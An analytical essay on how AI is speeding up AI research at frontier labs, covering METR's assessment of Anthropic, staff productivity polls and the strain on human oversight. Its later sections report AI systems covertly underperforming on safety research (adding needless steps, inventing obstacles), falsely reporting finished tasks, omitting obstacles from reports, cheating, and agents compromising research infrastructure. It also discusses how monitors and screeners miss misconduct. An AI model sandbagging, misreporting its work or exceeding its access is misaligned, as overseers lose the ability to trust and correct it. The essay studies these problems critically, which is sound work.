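This is one of the few published sensitivity figures for an AI reviewer in daily use at a lab. These bugs had all got past Anthropic's checks at the time, so the reviewer probably catches a larger share of ordinary bugs. But the essay doesn't give the false alarm rate, which largely determines whether the reviewer relieves the bottleneck. If 1% of changes had a serious bug and the reviewer wrongly flagged 5% of the rest, engineers would have to check about 15 false alarms for every bug it caught.

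Anthropic describes the bugs as mistakes by its engineers, so the test shows little about how well Claude finds errors in code that Claude wrote. Claude may be worse at finding those errors, since models from the same company tend to make the same mistakes. As Claude writes more of the code, its ability to find its own errors matters more than how many old human errors it can find.

### The 26% of research that Claude leads

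Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes three measures, one of which is the share of AI research and development that AI performs. To estimate this share across its research as a whole, the company examined internal records, including Slack messages, and rated the work on Epoch AI's automation scale. In August 2026, Claude led 26% of the work, with people only supervising (level 4 out of 5). It at least collaborated closely with people on more than 90% of the work, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. It did not work fully autonomously in any measured area.

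In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude diagnosed a broken data pipeline, repaired it, tested the repair and asked an engineer whether to deploy it. To reach level 5, Claude would have had to notice the problem and deploy the repair without involving anyone.

According to Mint, the share was under 1% in February, while The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* gives 1% in March. The steep rise may exaggerate how quickly Claude improved. A task counts towards the 26% only once it reaches level 4, so if many tasks were just below that level, a small improvement could have moved them all to level 4. Claude also provided some of the ratings.

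The result also depends on how Anthropic weights the tasks. The Rundown AI reports that Anthropic weights them by human working time, but AI changes how much time people spend on each task. Suppose people used to spend 30 hours a week on data preparation and 10 on planning. Claude then takes the lead on data preparation and cuts the human time to 5 hours. Claude now leads 75% of the work if tasks are weighted by the old hours, but 33% if they are weighted by the new ones.

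Neither share would show how much faster the research goes. If Claude's 26% took no time and the rest took as long as before, the work would go 1.35 times as fast. The true figure could be higher, because Claude also helps with most of the other work, or lower, because Claude's own part takes time and people have to supervise it. A commenter on Redwood Research's blog objects more fundamentally that the share of work done by AI doesn't account for how AI changes the work a company chooses to do.

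### Why staff estimates mislead

The labs have also asked employees how much AI helps. Anthropic's fourfold figure comes from a March 2026 poll of 130 people on its research teams. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI. The poll did not measure actual output.

Survey respondents had to estimate how long their work would have taken without AI, though few of them had recently worked without it. They may remember an agent writing a program in ten minutes and forget the hours they spent correcting another one. Anthropic expects the true gain was somewhat lower than reported, and cites METR research showing that developers can overestimate how much AI speeds them up.

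People also use AI for work they would otherwise have skipped. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives this as a reason to doubt the estimate. Anthropic asked people about projects they would have worked on anyway, but acknowledges that many may not have thought carefully about such details.

In one of Anthropic's own examples, from April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. But Anthropic had not assigned anyone to spend four years on this, and presents it as work that would not have happened without Claude. The fixes were useful, but probably worth less to the company than four years of an engineer's time on its most important projects, so counting them as four years of output would greatly overstate the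 gain from AI.

OpenAI surveyed 101 people in its research organisation about what they would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months. This is a better question because the answers involve a sacrifice. The median answer was 40% of their team's staff and, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power. If a team's output is proportional to its size, the first answer implies that agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive. A fourfold gain would justify giving up 75% of the team.

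The answer about computing power implies an even smaller gain. Under Kwa's formula for labour and computing power, a gain of about 1.3 times would make up for losing 30% of the computing power. These are rough conversions of hypothetical answers. Some respondents may have imagined going back to older agents instead of having none, which would make the implied gain smaller. They may also have been reluctant to part with colleagues for reasons other than output. Still, when the question asks respondents to give something up, the implied gain is much smaller than fourfold.

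In a smaller poll, 27 of 28 OpenAI researchers preferred the latest internal model over a mid-career engineer plus a model from 2024. The poll did not measure how much more work they get done with the newer model.

### Whether the models improve faster

Better models are the result that matters most for the growth equations. OpenAI's frontier models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on its internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. That is 17% higher than the 14 points a year on Epoch AI's own index since late 2024.

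The two indexes use different benchmarks, and OpenAI acknowledges that its models score higher on its own version, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*. This advantage would affect the yearly gain if it grew over time, but not if it stayed constant. The periods also differ. Agent running time at OpenAI overtook human working time only around June 2026, so most of the period came before the heaviest use of agents. Any benefit from that use may appear only in later models.

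In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, according to the news site Decrypt. The lab's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. AI wrote most of the lab's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes.

At the end of November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, told the Financial Times that Google's Gemini models were developing faster because of advances in recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to develop later ones, according to Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief*. Google would keep human oversight of the process, Mathur (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*.

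Press accounts of the interview contain no measurement of the effect. Kavukcuoglu also had a commercial reason to sound confident, since Google's parent company plans to spend about $205 billion in 2026 on AI infrastructure and other projects, and investors have worried about the return. The October figures are better evidence, but they predate the November release of Neon, the Gemini model he singled out as interesting. AI may have begun to speed up Google's progress since then, and a later reading of the same index could confirm this.

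## METR's estimate of acceleration at Anthropic and the disputes over it

In the late summer of 2026, Anthropic let METR examine records that labs normally keep private, including the scores of unreleased models. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on November 5, METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had before October 2025, and that AI was responsible for most of the increase. The finding covers only Anthropic, and Google DeepMind had reported no significant speed-up of its own a month earlier.

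### What METR could examine

METR's staff worked on the assessment from August 12 to October 29. The team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people and held about 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). According to METR's summary, quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the data included benchmark scores for internal models, past gains in algorithmic efficiency, computing power used for training, headcount, staff surveys, code output, spending on AI agents and internal documents about autonomous research.

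METR's access was limited. The interviews excluded particularly sensitive topics, and in a few cases Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models. METR therefore had to rely on Anthropic's scores instead of running its own tests. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion.

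METR took no payment but used free tokens from Anthropic, mostly to analyse data. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also acknowledges that it could lose access in future if it criticises a company's redactions.

METR's team does not seem to have been looking for a dramatic result. It says a marked acceleration would have been surprising, because research has diminishing returns and progress depends partly on growing computing power. According to thezvi, the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

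### From index scores to an acceleration factor

METR's main measure is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The calculation compares how fast the scores of Anthropic's models rose in two periods. Suppose they rose by 19 points in the 19 months from March 2024 to October 2025, or 12 points a year, and by 23 points in the next year. The acceleration factor is then 23 ÷ 12, or 1.9.

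METR's actual estimate is also 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, which would mean Anthropic made about two years of progress at the old pace in one year. METR's overall judgement of "around twice" also draws on non-public evidence. METR would not be surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3, and not everyone on the team agreed with the central estimate.

The confidence interval is narrower than the real uncertainty. Brinsa explains that it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models or the assumptions behind the index. When METR varied its assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

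This assumption matters because ability has no natural unit. Suppose three successive models, released a year apart, solve 50%, 90% and 99% of a benchmark's tasks. If the difficulty of the tasks follows a normal distribution (the bell curve), the second step is 18% smaller than the first, so progress has slowed. If it follows a logistic distribution, which has more extremely easy and extremely hard tasks, the second step is 9% larger, so progress has sped up. The choice of distribution affects the result more as models approach full marks, and METR notes that they are doing so on more and more of Anthropic's benchmarks.

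Including models from all developers in the analysis lowers the estimate from 1.9 to 1.4. According to Bot Mutiny, METR offers two explanations for the gap. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make 1.9 an overestimate, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models, which would be a reason to trust 1.9.

Anthropic's progress may also have been unusually slow in the earlier period. In the invented example, if a normal pace had been 16 points a year rather than 12, the same 23 points would give a factor of only 1.4, with no change in the recent models.

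### Unreleased models

The estimate also depends on models that nobody outside Anthropic could use at the time. The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three that METR calls Models 2, 3 and 4, whose training ended between July and October 2026. METR placed each unreleased model on the timeline at the date when most Anthropic employees could use it.

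These models help distinguish a faster trend from a single jump. Anthropic had earlier calculated that its best models were gaining about 13.6 points a year up to Claude Opus 4.6. Claude Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above that trend line, but Claude Opus 4.7 was only about one point above it. A single 5.8-point jump in a year of otherwise normal progress would make that year look 1.4 times as fast as usual. thezvi argues that people who looked only at public models could still believe in a one-off jump at Mythos, but that the internal models made this explanation untenable.

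Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) says the internal models also explain why METR's figure is higher than the one Anthropic had published with Claude Haiku 5.5. But the later slope covers only about a year, so the last few models influence it heavily.

| Estimate | Acceleration factor |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, with Claude Opus 5.5 | At least 1.5 |
| Anthropic, with Claude Haiku 5.5 | About 1.7 |
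| METR's main analysis, including newer unreleased models | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR, with other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| METR, with models from all developers | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 (1.3 or 3 would not be surprising) |

Almost all of these figures point to some acceleration, but the benchmark scores alone do not establish a doubling, and a speedup of only 1.1 times would leave little to explain.

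### Whether AI caused the acceleration

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. If training compute had tripled every year both before and after October 2025, for example, it would have contributed to progress in both periods, but it could not explain why progress was faster in the second.

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current increase in the pace of Anthropic's progress, not 80% of the progress itself. If the pace has doubled, this would mean that AI alone has made progress 1.8 times as fast.

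The 80% is a subjective estimate, and Anthropic's staff did not agree on the figure. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they now tried far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest cause of the speed-up. METR believes that causes other than AI contributed substantially to the acceleration when it began in late 2025.

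Growth in computing power for experiments is another possible cause of the acceleration. Tadepalli included this growth in a calculation and attributed less than half of the acceleration to AI. METR's finding about training compute does not refute that calculation, because a lab can run many more experiments without increasing the growth rate of its final training runs.

nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread of short posts begun in 2024, offers a different explanation. On Epoch AI's ordinary index, progress at the frontier became about twice as fast in 2024, around the time of the first reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. This acceleration came from OpenAI's models, and Anthropic's showed no sign of it. Anthropic's trend then changed in late 2025, also by a factor of about two. Nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's speed-up,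 because agents were not yet good enough. nostalgebraist therefore asks whether Anthropic simply got the same benefit from large-scale reinforcement learning about a year later.

This explanation fits the timing of the change and METR's own view of late 2025. But reinforcement learning had probably started to help Anthropic earlier, as Kaplan's comparison of the Claude Sonnet models suggests. If the cause was a one-off improvement in method, progress should continue at a steady, higher pace, as OpenAI's did, whereas the pace should keep rising if better AI keeps speeding up research.

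The estimates rose from 1.5 to 1.7 to 1.9 as newer models came out, and METR mentions signs that some growth rates had increased further. This slightly favours continuing feedback, but all three estimates lie within METR's confidence interval, so the rise could be noise. The slope over the next few models should be more informative.

METR's 80% estimate, even if correct, covers every use of AI, from a researcher asking Claude to fix a training script to a loop that makes thousands of attempts overnight. METR published no separate figures for large screened runs or for individual stages of training. To isolate the effect of screened runs, Anthropic would have to record which improvements in a new model came from them and how much each added.

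The interviews suggest that such runs were not the main cause. Staff told METR that AI speeds up research mostly by helping people rather than by working on its own. AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training, although researchers described "signs of life".

### Room for further acceleration

METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop further progress in the next 12 months. It considered limits on algorithmic progress, computing power for training and experiments, and data. But its understanding of these limits changed several times as it received more detailed information, and it is not confident in the conclusion. Anthropic redacted the details.

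Even without a bottleneck, progress may not keep accelerating, because research effort may not grow fast enough to make up for new ideas becoming harder to find. METR concludes that there is a significant risk of faster acceleration, but does not forecast it.

### The 12-fold staff poll

Anthropic's employees gave much higher estimates of how much AI sped up their work. Brinsa describes informal Slack polls in which staff used emoji reactions to estimate their own speed-up. The October average was about twelvefold with the company's strongest internal model, roughly double the figure they had given for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

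METR treated the polls as very weak evidence. Respondents put little effort into their answers, and speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company to the same degree. The answers also have the same weaknesses as those in Anthropic's March poll.

The polls would be hard to interpret even if everyone had answered accurately. Under the formula Kwa used for labour and computing power, a 12-fold gain in labour would make research 3.9 times as fast if computing power stayed the same. By Cotra's rough estimate for late 2026, however, doubling the overall pace of AI progress would take a tenfold gain, so a 12-fold gain would fit METR's conclusion quite well. METR therefore says only that the interviews and surveys are consistent with a doubling, which they can do little to confirm.

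### Checkable tasks and discoveries in the world

AECI mostly measures well-specified tasks, which a program or a language model can grade. METR warns that the acceleration may not extend to "messy" tasks, according to Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. METR's *Notes*, a page of short research updates, illustrates the difference with a March 2026 study in which software project maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the agents' repairs that passed a standard benchmark's tests.

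A flaw like this does not necessarily distort an acceleration factor. If benchmarks had overstated progress by a factor of two in both periods, the error would cancel when METR divided one slope by the other. The factor would be too high only if the gap between benchmarks and real work had widened. That could have happened if Anthropic had shifted its training towards automatically scored tasks, which are the easiest to use in large-scale reinforcement learning. The factor could also be too low, since METR found that AECI had sometimes grown more slowly than the models' real-world impact.

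Counting discoveries is one way to measure acceleration without benchmarks. *Have We Seen an Acceleration in Discoveries?*, an August 2026 study for METR by Cunningham and Rush, examined public records of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms to see whether language models had sped them up. Outsiders can check such records, unlike the scores of unreleased models. But the records cover everyone's use of AI, not just one lab's, and a simple count gives a minor result the same weight as a famous one. The records can also lag behind what labs know. About two months after the study, for example, OpenAI's October mathematics release added hundreds of results in one day. The lag is probably worse for AI research, because labs have commercial reasons never to publish their best methods.

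### The redactions

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the published version, and it redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The redactions covered key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its own conclusions depended on the redacted material.

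ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, defended the decision. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. But he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and that publishing them "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", which would increase the risks METR was worried about. He called this a trade-off that Anthropic was still weighing.

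The argument is strong for technical methods, which other labs could copy, but less convincing for overall estimates, which would reveal much less about how to achieve the same gains. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, the redactions also limited how METR could share more detailed estimates of the acceleration. Some of those figures could still help competitors, for instance if they showed which stage of training had improved most.

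thezvi infers from the redactions that METR has a stronger case than it was allowed to publish. METR's own description is more cautious. It says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain how to combine it. Full publication might therefore not have settled the dispute, but it would have let outsiders test the 80% estimate, for which the public evidence is thinnest. thezvi's proposed remedy is for Congress to demand the full report.

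### Anthropic's threshold for dramatic acceleration

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing the risks of more capable models, includes a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of AI research. METR and Anthropic had been arguing about the company's evidence on automated research for months before the November assessment.

In May, METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. The report relied partly on a survey of how staff used the models, but METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its sample size, framing and coarse questions. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the report also relied heavily on internal tests and monitoring that the public could not see.

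METR's more fundamental objection was that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility of a large acceleration before AI could fully automate research. The November findings support this objection, since METR estimated that Anthropic's pace had doubled even though people still directed the research and AI mostly assisted them. A company that waited for fully autonomous researchers before raising the alarm could miss such an acceleration.

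Anthropic's next risk report, in August, did address partial acceleration. Its public version described AI as making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version, which METR also read, was less definite. Its central estimate was just under 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely to be too high than too low. But Anthropic added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall."

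METR calculated from the private report that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. The public report's wording, "less than two", was consistent with this central estimate, but METR suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. The criticism is fair because the difference between 1.97 and 2 is tiny compared with the uncertainty in any of these estimates. METR concluded that the public report understated the acceleration overall.

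In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published with the November assessment, METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the models of July 15 were low. But it thought those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The two judgements are compatible because an early warning is supposed to come before the danger.

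thezvi quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who went further and concluded from the assessment and Anthropic's policy that the company appeared to have already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold. thezvi was not surprised by the result and argues that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away.

Whether Anthropic has crossed a threshold of twofold acceleration depends partly on which acceleration the policy counts. If it counts all acceleration, METR's central estimate is almost exactly at the threshold. If it counts only the part caused by AI, 80% of a doubling gives a factor of 1.8, just below the threshold. METR's wider range of 1.3 to 3 for total acceleration would put AI's contribution between about 1.2 and 2.6, so it is not possible to say with confidence whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold. But the threshold serves as an early warning,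 so a real possibility of having crossed it is a good reason to act.

thezvi's extrapolation needs much more than a doubling. It assumes that AI will soon progress from helping researchers to replacing them, and METR had seen only early signs of that. thezvi also cites Benjamin Todd, who extended Anthropic's figures for the share of research that Claude leads and got near-full automation by the end of 2027. But the steep rise in that share may partly reflect how Anthropic rates tasks, so it is a poor basis for extrapolation.

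McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions and said AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, but it was hard to say by how much. He promised that the company would publish its own analysis in the following weeks, including where it stood in relation to its scaling policy.

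## What happens to human oversight as output grows

As research speeds up, people have more output to check and less time to check each result. In a loop with a screener, human oversight can fail because people can't read enough of the output, because they misjudge what they read, or because the screener rejects the attempts they most need to see.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, addressed oversight in its *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). According to a summary by Inc. Russia, AISI warned that if AI systems produce more code and experiments than people can check, companies will have to hand the checking to other AI systems, and errors those systems miss may affect later models. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* quotes the letter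 as saying there is "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems. AISI says it is highly uncertain about how fast AI will develop, and many of its figures are the labs' own estimates. The letter is about automated AI research in general, but using a weaker model as a screener is one way to hand over the checking.

### More work than people can read

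*#waskannschonpassieren* (2026), a German blog post by ai-monitor, reports that about 30,000 agents work at the same time on Anthropic's internal platform. If each agent finished one attempt a day and a person needed half an hour to read each report, Anthropic would need 1,875 people reading eight hours a day. Many of the agents probably work together on the same tasks, so the number of finished reports should be much lower. But even a tenth as many reports would occupy almost 190 people, and human code review is already a bottleneck there. Half an hour is also a low estimate for open-ended research, where a careful expert review can take days.

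A screener reduces how much people have to read, but most of what it passes can still be bad, which makes human mistakes more harmful. In the earlier example of 10,000 attempts, people received 80 good reports and 495 bad ones. If they accept 90% of the good reports and 10% of the bad ones, 72 good results and about 50 bad ones enter the archive that the generator builds on. If time pressure makes them accept 20% of the bad ones, 99 bad results enter the archive, outnumbering the good ones.

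Hurried reviewers may also rely too much on the screener's score. This would be an example of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when it is wrong. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2012 review of this bias when it warns that people who have to check a lot of AI-generated research quickly will catch fewer mistakes. The review predates today's language models, so it is weak evidence of how large the effect would be in a research loop.

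A lab could measure the effect by planting reports it knows to be bad and counting how many its staff accept. It could show the screener's score to half the reviewers and hide it from the rest. At half an hour per report, reading 100 planted reports would take 50 hours of staff time.

### Errors that people don't recognise

A lab with enough reviewers would still have a problem if those reviewers consistently misjudged certain kinds of work. Bowkis and colleagues at AISI make this argument about alignment research, which studies how to make AI systems behave as intended. They consider a plan in which each generation of agents helps determine whether the next is safe. The agents and their human colleagues produce a safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the new model is not covertly pursuing its own goals. Bowkis and colleagues argue that this assessment could be badly wrong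 even if the agents are not sabotaging the work.

The argument depends on how well people can judge different tasks. A proof is either valid or not, and experts will usually agree on which. Other tasks, such as deciding whether a picture contains a bus, have no clear criteria, but people still judge them well. Tasks are dangerous when they have no clear criteria and human judgement of them is systematically flawed. One example is deciding how much a test on a small, safe model reveals about a far more capable one.

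Training on human feedback can make the remaining errors harder to find. Suppose an agent's work contains 50 errors that reviewers would notice and 10 that they would miss. If training removes 45 of the noticeable errors and none of the others, the total falls from 60 to 15. But reviewers now miss two-thirds of the errors, up from a sixth. They find only five and may conclude that the work is nearly flawless.

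Agents may also make mistakes that people would not think to look for. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an agent that puts the purpose of a test in a file name, which lets the model taking the test tell what the test is for. A human researcher would be unlikely to make this mistake. In future, agents may produce arguments that no person can follow.

Even when every paper is sound, errors can arise when someone combines the results. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers by the same agent, each with evidence that a new model is safe. If the risk starts at 50% and each paper independently halves the odds that the model is dangerous, the risk falls to 0.1%. But if there is a 20% chance that all ten rely on the same false assumption and therefore provide no evidence, the risk is about 10%. A research loop with one generator is likely to produce such shared assumptions, and more papers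 would not remove them.

In most sciences, later work exposes mistakes. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through a substance called the aether, until experiments and a better theory led them to abandon the idea. A lab cannot rely on this process if the first sign of an error in its safety assessment is a dangerous model already in use.

The paper presents an argument rather than an experiment, and it does not measure how many errors reviewers miss. Its examples of current misconduct include GPT-5.5 falsely reporting that it had finished impossible coding tasks in 29% of samples. People caught these errors, and the paper acknowledges that many current errors are fairly easy to catch. It discusses automated research in general, not loops with a weak screener. A screener would add another judge whose approval the agents could learn to win.

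### Research that a program can score

Giving agents only checkable tasks would avoid much of this problem. Fatigue and polished writing do not affect a proof checker's results. Anthropic's agents made real progress on ten alignment failures that programs could score. The full paper, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), cites Bowkis and colleagues and concedes that its results may not apply to open-ended research that is hard to supervise. Its benchmarks and auditing tools were only proxies for a model's behavior in real use.

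People still have to judge whether a score measures the right thing. When Anthropic's agents optimised a single prompt-injection benchmark, other benchmarks revealed the problem, but the researchers had to know to check them.

Checkable tasks are also more common in capabilities research. A lab can usually test directly whether a model has become better at coding, but it cannot safely give a powerful model the chance to do serious harm to see whether it would. A lab that limited its loops to checkable tasks would probably speed up capabilities research more than safety research. AISI's *Technical primer* warns of a similar imbalance, in which AI capabilities advance faster than people can measure them, assess the risks and test safeguards.

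Bowkis and colleagues suggest experiments that would bring evidence to the dispute. In one, non-experts would use AI help to judge work that experts can already judge reliably, to test whether the help led to the right verdict. In another, one team would have an agent hide errors in a collection of papers, and a second team would try to find them with help from other agents. A lab could use the same collection to test its screener.

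### Covert underperformance on safety research

People also have to trust that the generator made a proper attempt. In August 2026, OpenAI researchers noticed that GPT-6 Astra was doing strangely poor work on safety research. It abandoned solutions that worked, added unnecessary preparatory steps and reported obstacles that did not exist or that it had caused. *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, by thezvi, quotes OpenAI's November study of the problem. One project, on how to test models for sabotage, was stuck for days until the researchers switched to another model.

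OpenAI then built pairs of coding tasks to measure the effect, according to IT之家's Chinese news report *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*. The two tasks in a pair had the same technical content, but different names, comments and documentation made one look like safety research and the other like capabilities research. Astra completed about 10% of the graded items under the safety framing and about 16% under the capabilities framing. The older GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap.

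OpenAI also recalculated the gap after leaving out certain runs.

| Runs included | Gap between the two framings |
|---|---|
| All runs | 6 points |
| Without open refusals | 5 points |
| Also without runs where the written reasoning contained a decision to withhold help | 4.7 points |
| Also without runs where it contained even a brief ethical doubt | 0.75 points |

Open refusals and stated decisions therefore account for little of the gap, while ethical doubts are closely associated with it. This does not prove that the doubts caused the poor work, since a model may also express more of them when a run is going badly for other reasons.

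OpenAI found signs of the same behaviour in its employees' everyday use of Astra. In 0.25% of safety requests and 0.11% of capabilities requests, the model explicitly decided in its reasoning to withhold help without telling the user. The true rates may be higher, because most of the gap in the experiment remained after OpenAI removed the runs where the model's reasoning contained such a decision. In most of the sessions that first worried the researchers, the reasoning showed no obvious decision to do less, and OpenAI's monitors did not flag the behaviour as misalignment.

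The simplest explanation is that Astra was too cautious. Some safety research looks like misuse, such as asking a model to find ways to attack another model. Telling Astra to be careful made the gap 50% larger. According to IT之家, the gap grew from almost nothing to six points during reinforcement learning. One of the automatic graders in that training sometimes scored covert underperformance above both full help and open refusal, but OpenAI could not establish that this grader was the cause. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra was strategically trying to obstruct safety research, though it could not rule out motives that did not appear in the written reasoning.

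If a model hides its refusal to help, an innocent motive does not make its work more reliable. The AI researcher Neel Nanda, quoted by thezvi, points out that a well-aligned model that did not want to help would say so. A researcher can respond to an open refusal by rephrasing the request or using another model, but a hidden refusal looks like evidence that the idea does not work.

OpenAI studied agents in general and did not test a loop with a screener. Such a loop would probably make the problem harder to notice. The researchers found it because they worked closely with Astra and could compare it with another model. A screener would rightly reject a weak safety attempt as poor research. If the share of good attempts fell by 40%, in line with the experiment, the screener in the earlier example would pass 48 good attempts instead of 80, and its precision would fall from 13.9% to 8.8%. The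 lab might then decide that the safety problem was too hard and move its computing power elsewhere.

Later evidence does not suggest that AI agents are becoming easier to trust. According to thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave known obstacles out of their reports. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that many of the properties that let people monitor AI agents are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

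### The attempts that nobody sees

When people read only what a screener passes, they can also get a false impression of the whole loop. For example, human reviewers found integrity problems in 28% of the FARS papers, but in only 2% of the reviews that gave a passing score. Someone who saw only the best-rated papers would have thought that FARS rarely misreported its work. These ratings came from people, and a model's selection could differ. A text-only screener that rewards polished false claims might pass more of the papers with integrity problems.

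A screener can filter out useful warnings. Suppose an attempt to make training cheaper fails, but shows that the new method makes a model more likely to deceive its users. A screener that scores reports on improvements would give this one a low score, although people responsible for safety would want to read it. A lab could have the screener flag surprising or worrying results separately, whatever their score. This would give people more to read, and a weak model may not recognise which results are worrying.

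The closest evidence on screened loops comes from the Agents4Science conference and Anthropic's check for cheating. AI models made the first selection in both cases, but neither case shows how much that selection missed. Anthropic's check found cheating in 39 transcripts, but Opus 4.8 saw only the transcripts that Sonnet 5 passed on, so it could not catch cheating in the ones Sonnet 5 wrongly left out.

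Bowkis and colleagues discuss a similar arrangement, in which an agent picks a few key papers from a large body of research for a safety assessment. This makes the evidence easier to combine, but people have to trust the agent's judgement about which papers matter. They suggest instead that an agent could produce a small number of new studies that convey the findings of the whole collection. A second agent would read only these studies and try to predict the conclusions of the original papers. More accurate predictions would indicate that the new studies had kept more of the information. People would then read a condensed version of all the research instead of a selection. But if the original papers shared an error, accurate predictions would reproduce it.

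### The cost of monitoring

A monitor can read every attempt, including those the screener rejects. OpenAI has said that monitoring can use about 20% as much computing power as the model activity it checks, according to the Ukrainian news site irtafax. At that rate, a lab with enough computing power for 10,000 unmonitored attempts could make about 8,333 if it monitored them all.

Monitoring costs far more than screening, mainly because a monitor has to follow what an agent did over hours or days, whereas a screener may read only the report. The agents in the shadow evaluations used at least $1,000 in model fees per paper. If each attempt cost that much, monitoring 10,000 attempts would cost about $2 million, while having Haiku judge each report once would cost $55 in total. A lab could save money by monitoring only risky work, but it would have to know in advance which work was risky.

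The Astra study shows that this expense does not guarantee detection. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expects that confidence in monitoring will increasingly limit AI progress. If he is right, a lab that treats monitoring as optional will either have to slow down later or run agents it cannot oversee.

### Random checks of rejected work

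People can also read a random sample of the rejected attempts. Checking 200 takes 100 hours and, as the earlier example showed, usually turns up no good ones. Sampling is more useful for finding common misconduct. At the 2.4% rate of attempted cheating in Anthropic's study, a sample of 200 would contain about five cases. Astra explicitly decided to withhold help on 0.25% of safety requests, and at that rate the chance of finding at least one case would be 39%.

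Subtle underperformance is harder still to detect. Suppose reviewers check one requirement in each attempt, and agents meet it in 10% of safety attempts and 16% of capabilities attempts. The reviewers would have to read about 490 attempts of each kind for an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. That would take 490 hours, and the difference would mean little unless the two sets of tasks were equally hard. Matched tests like OpenAI's are better for finding this kind of problem.

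A simple program should choose the sample, because a sample chosen by the screener or the generator would again depend on a model's judgement. Reviewers also need the code and logs, since a report may leave out what went wrong. Even then, reviewers will catch only errors that people can recognise.

### Pausing training

On July 20, 2026, OpenAI shut down a service it used for training after discovering that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It later restored the service with tighter restrictions, and it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. This incident also involved agents in general, and there is no sign that a screener played a part.

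The pause did not stop all research. Some work resumed under stronger controls, and most of the computing power that Astra experiments used between July 20 and August 6 went to testing safety and security improvements. Researchers can therefore use a pause, and some of the lab's computing power, to fix problems.

In August, OpenAI restricted Astra after early evidence of dangerous hacking abilities, but most of the freed computing power went to other models. Based on OpenAI's percentages, total computing power for this group of workloads fell by only about 2%. Restricting one model may therefore do little to slow a lab's overall research. OpenAI concludes that discussions about the pace of AI should cover how computing power freed by new controls is used.

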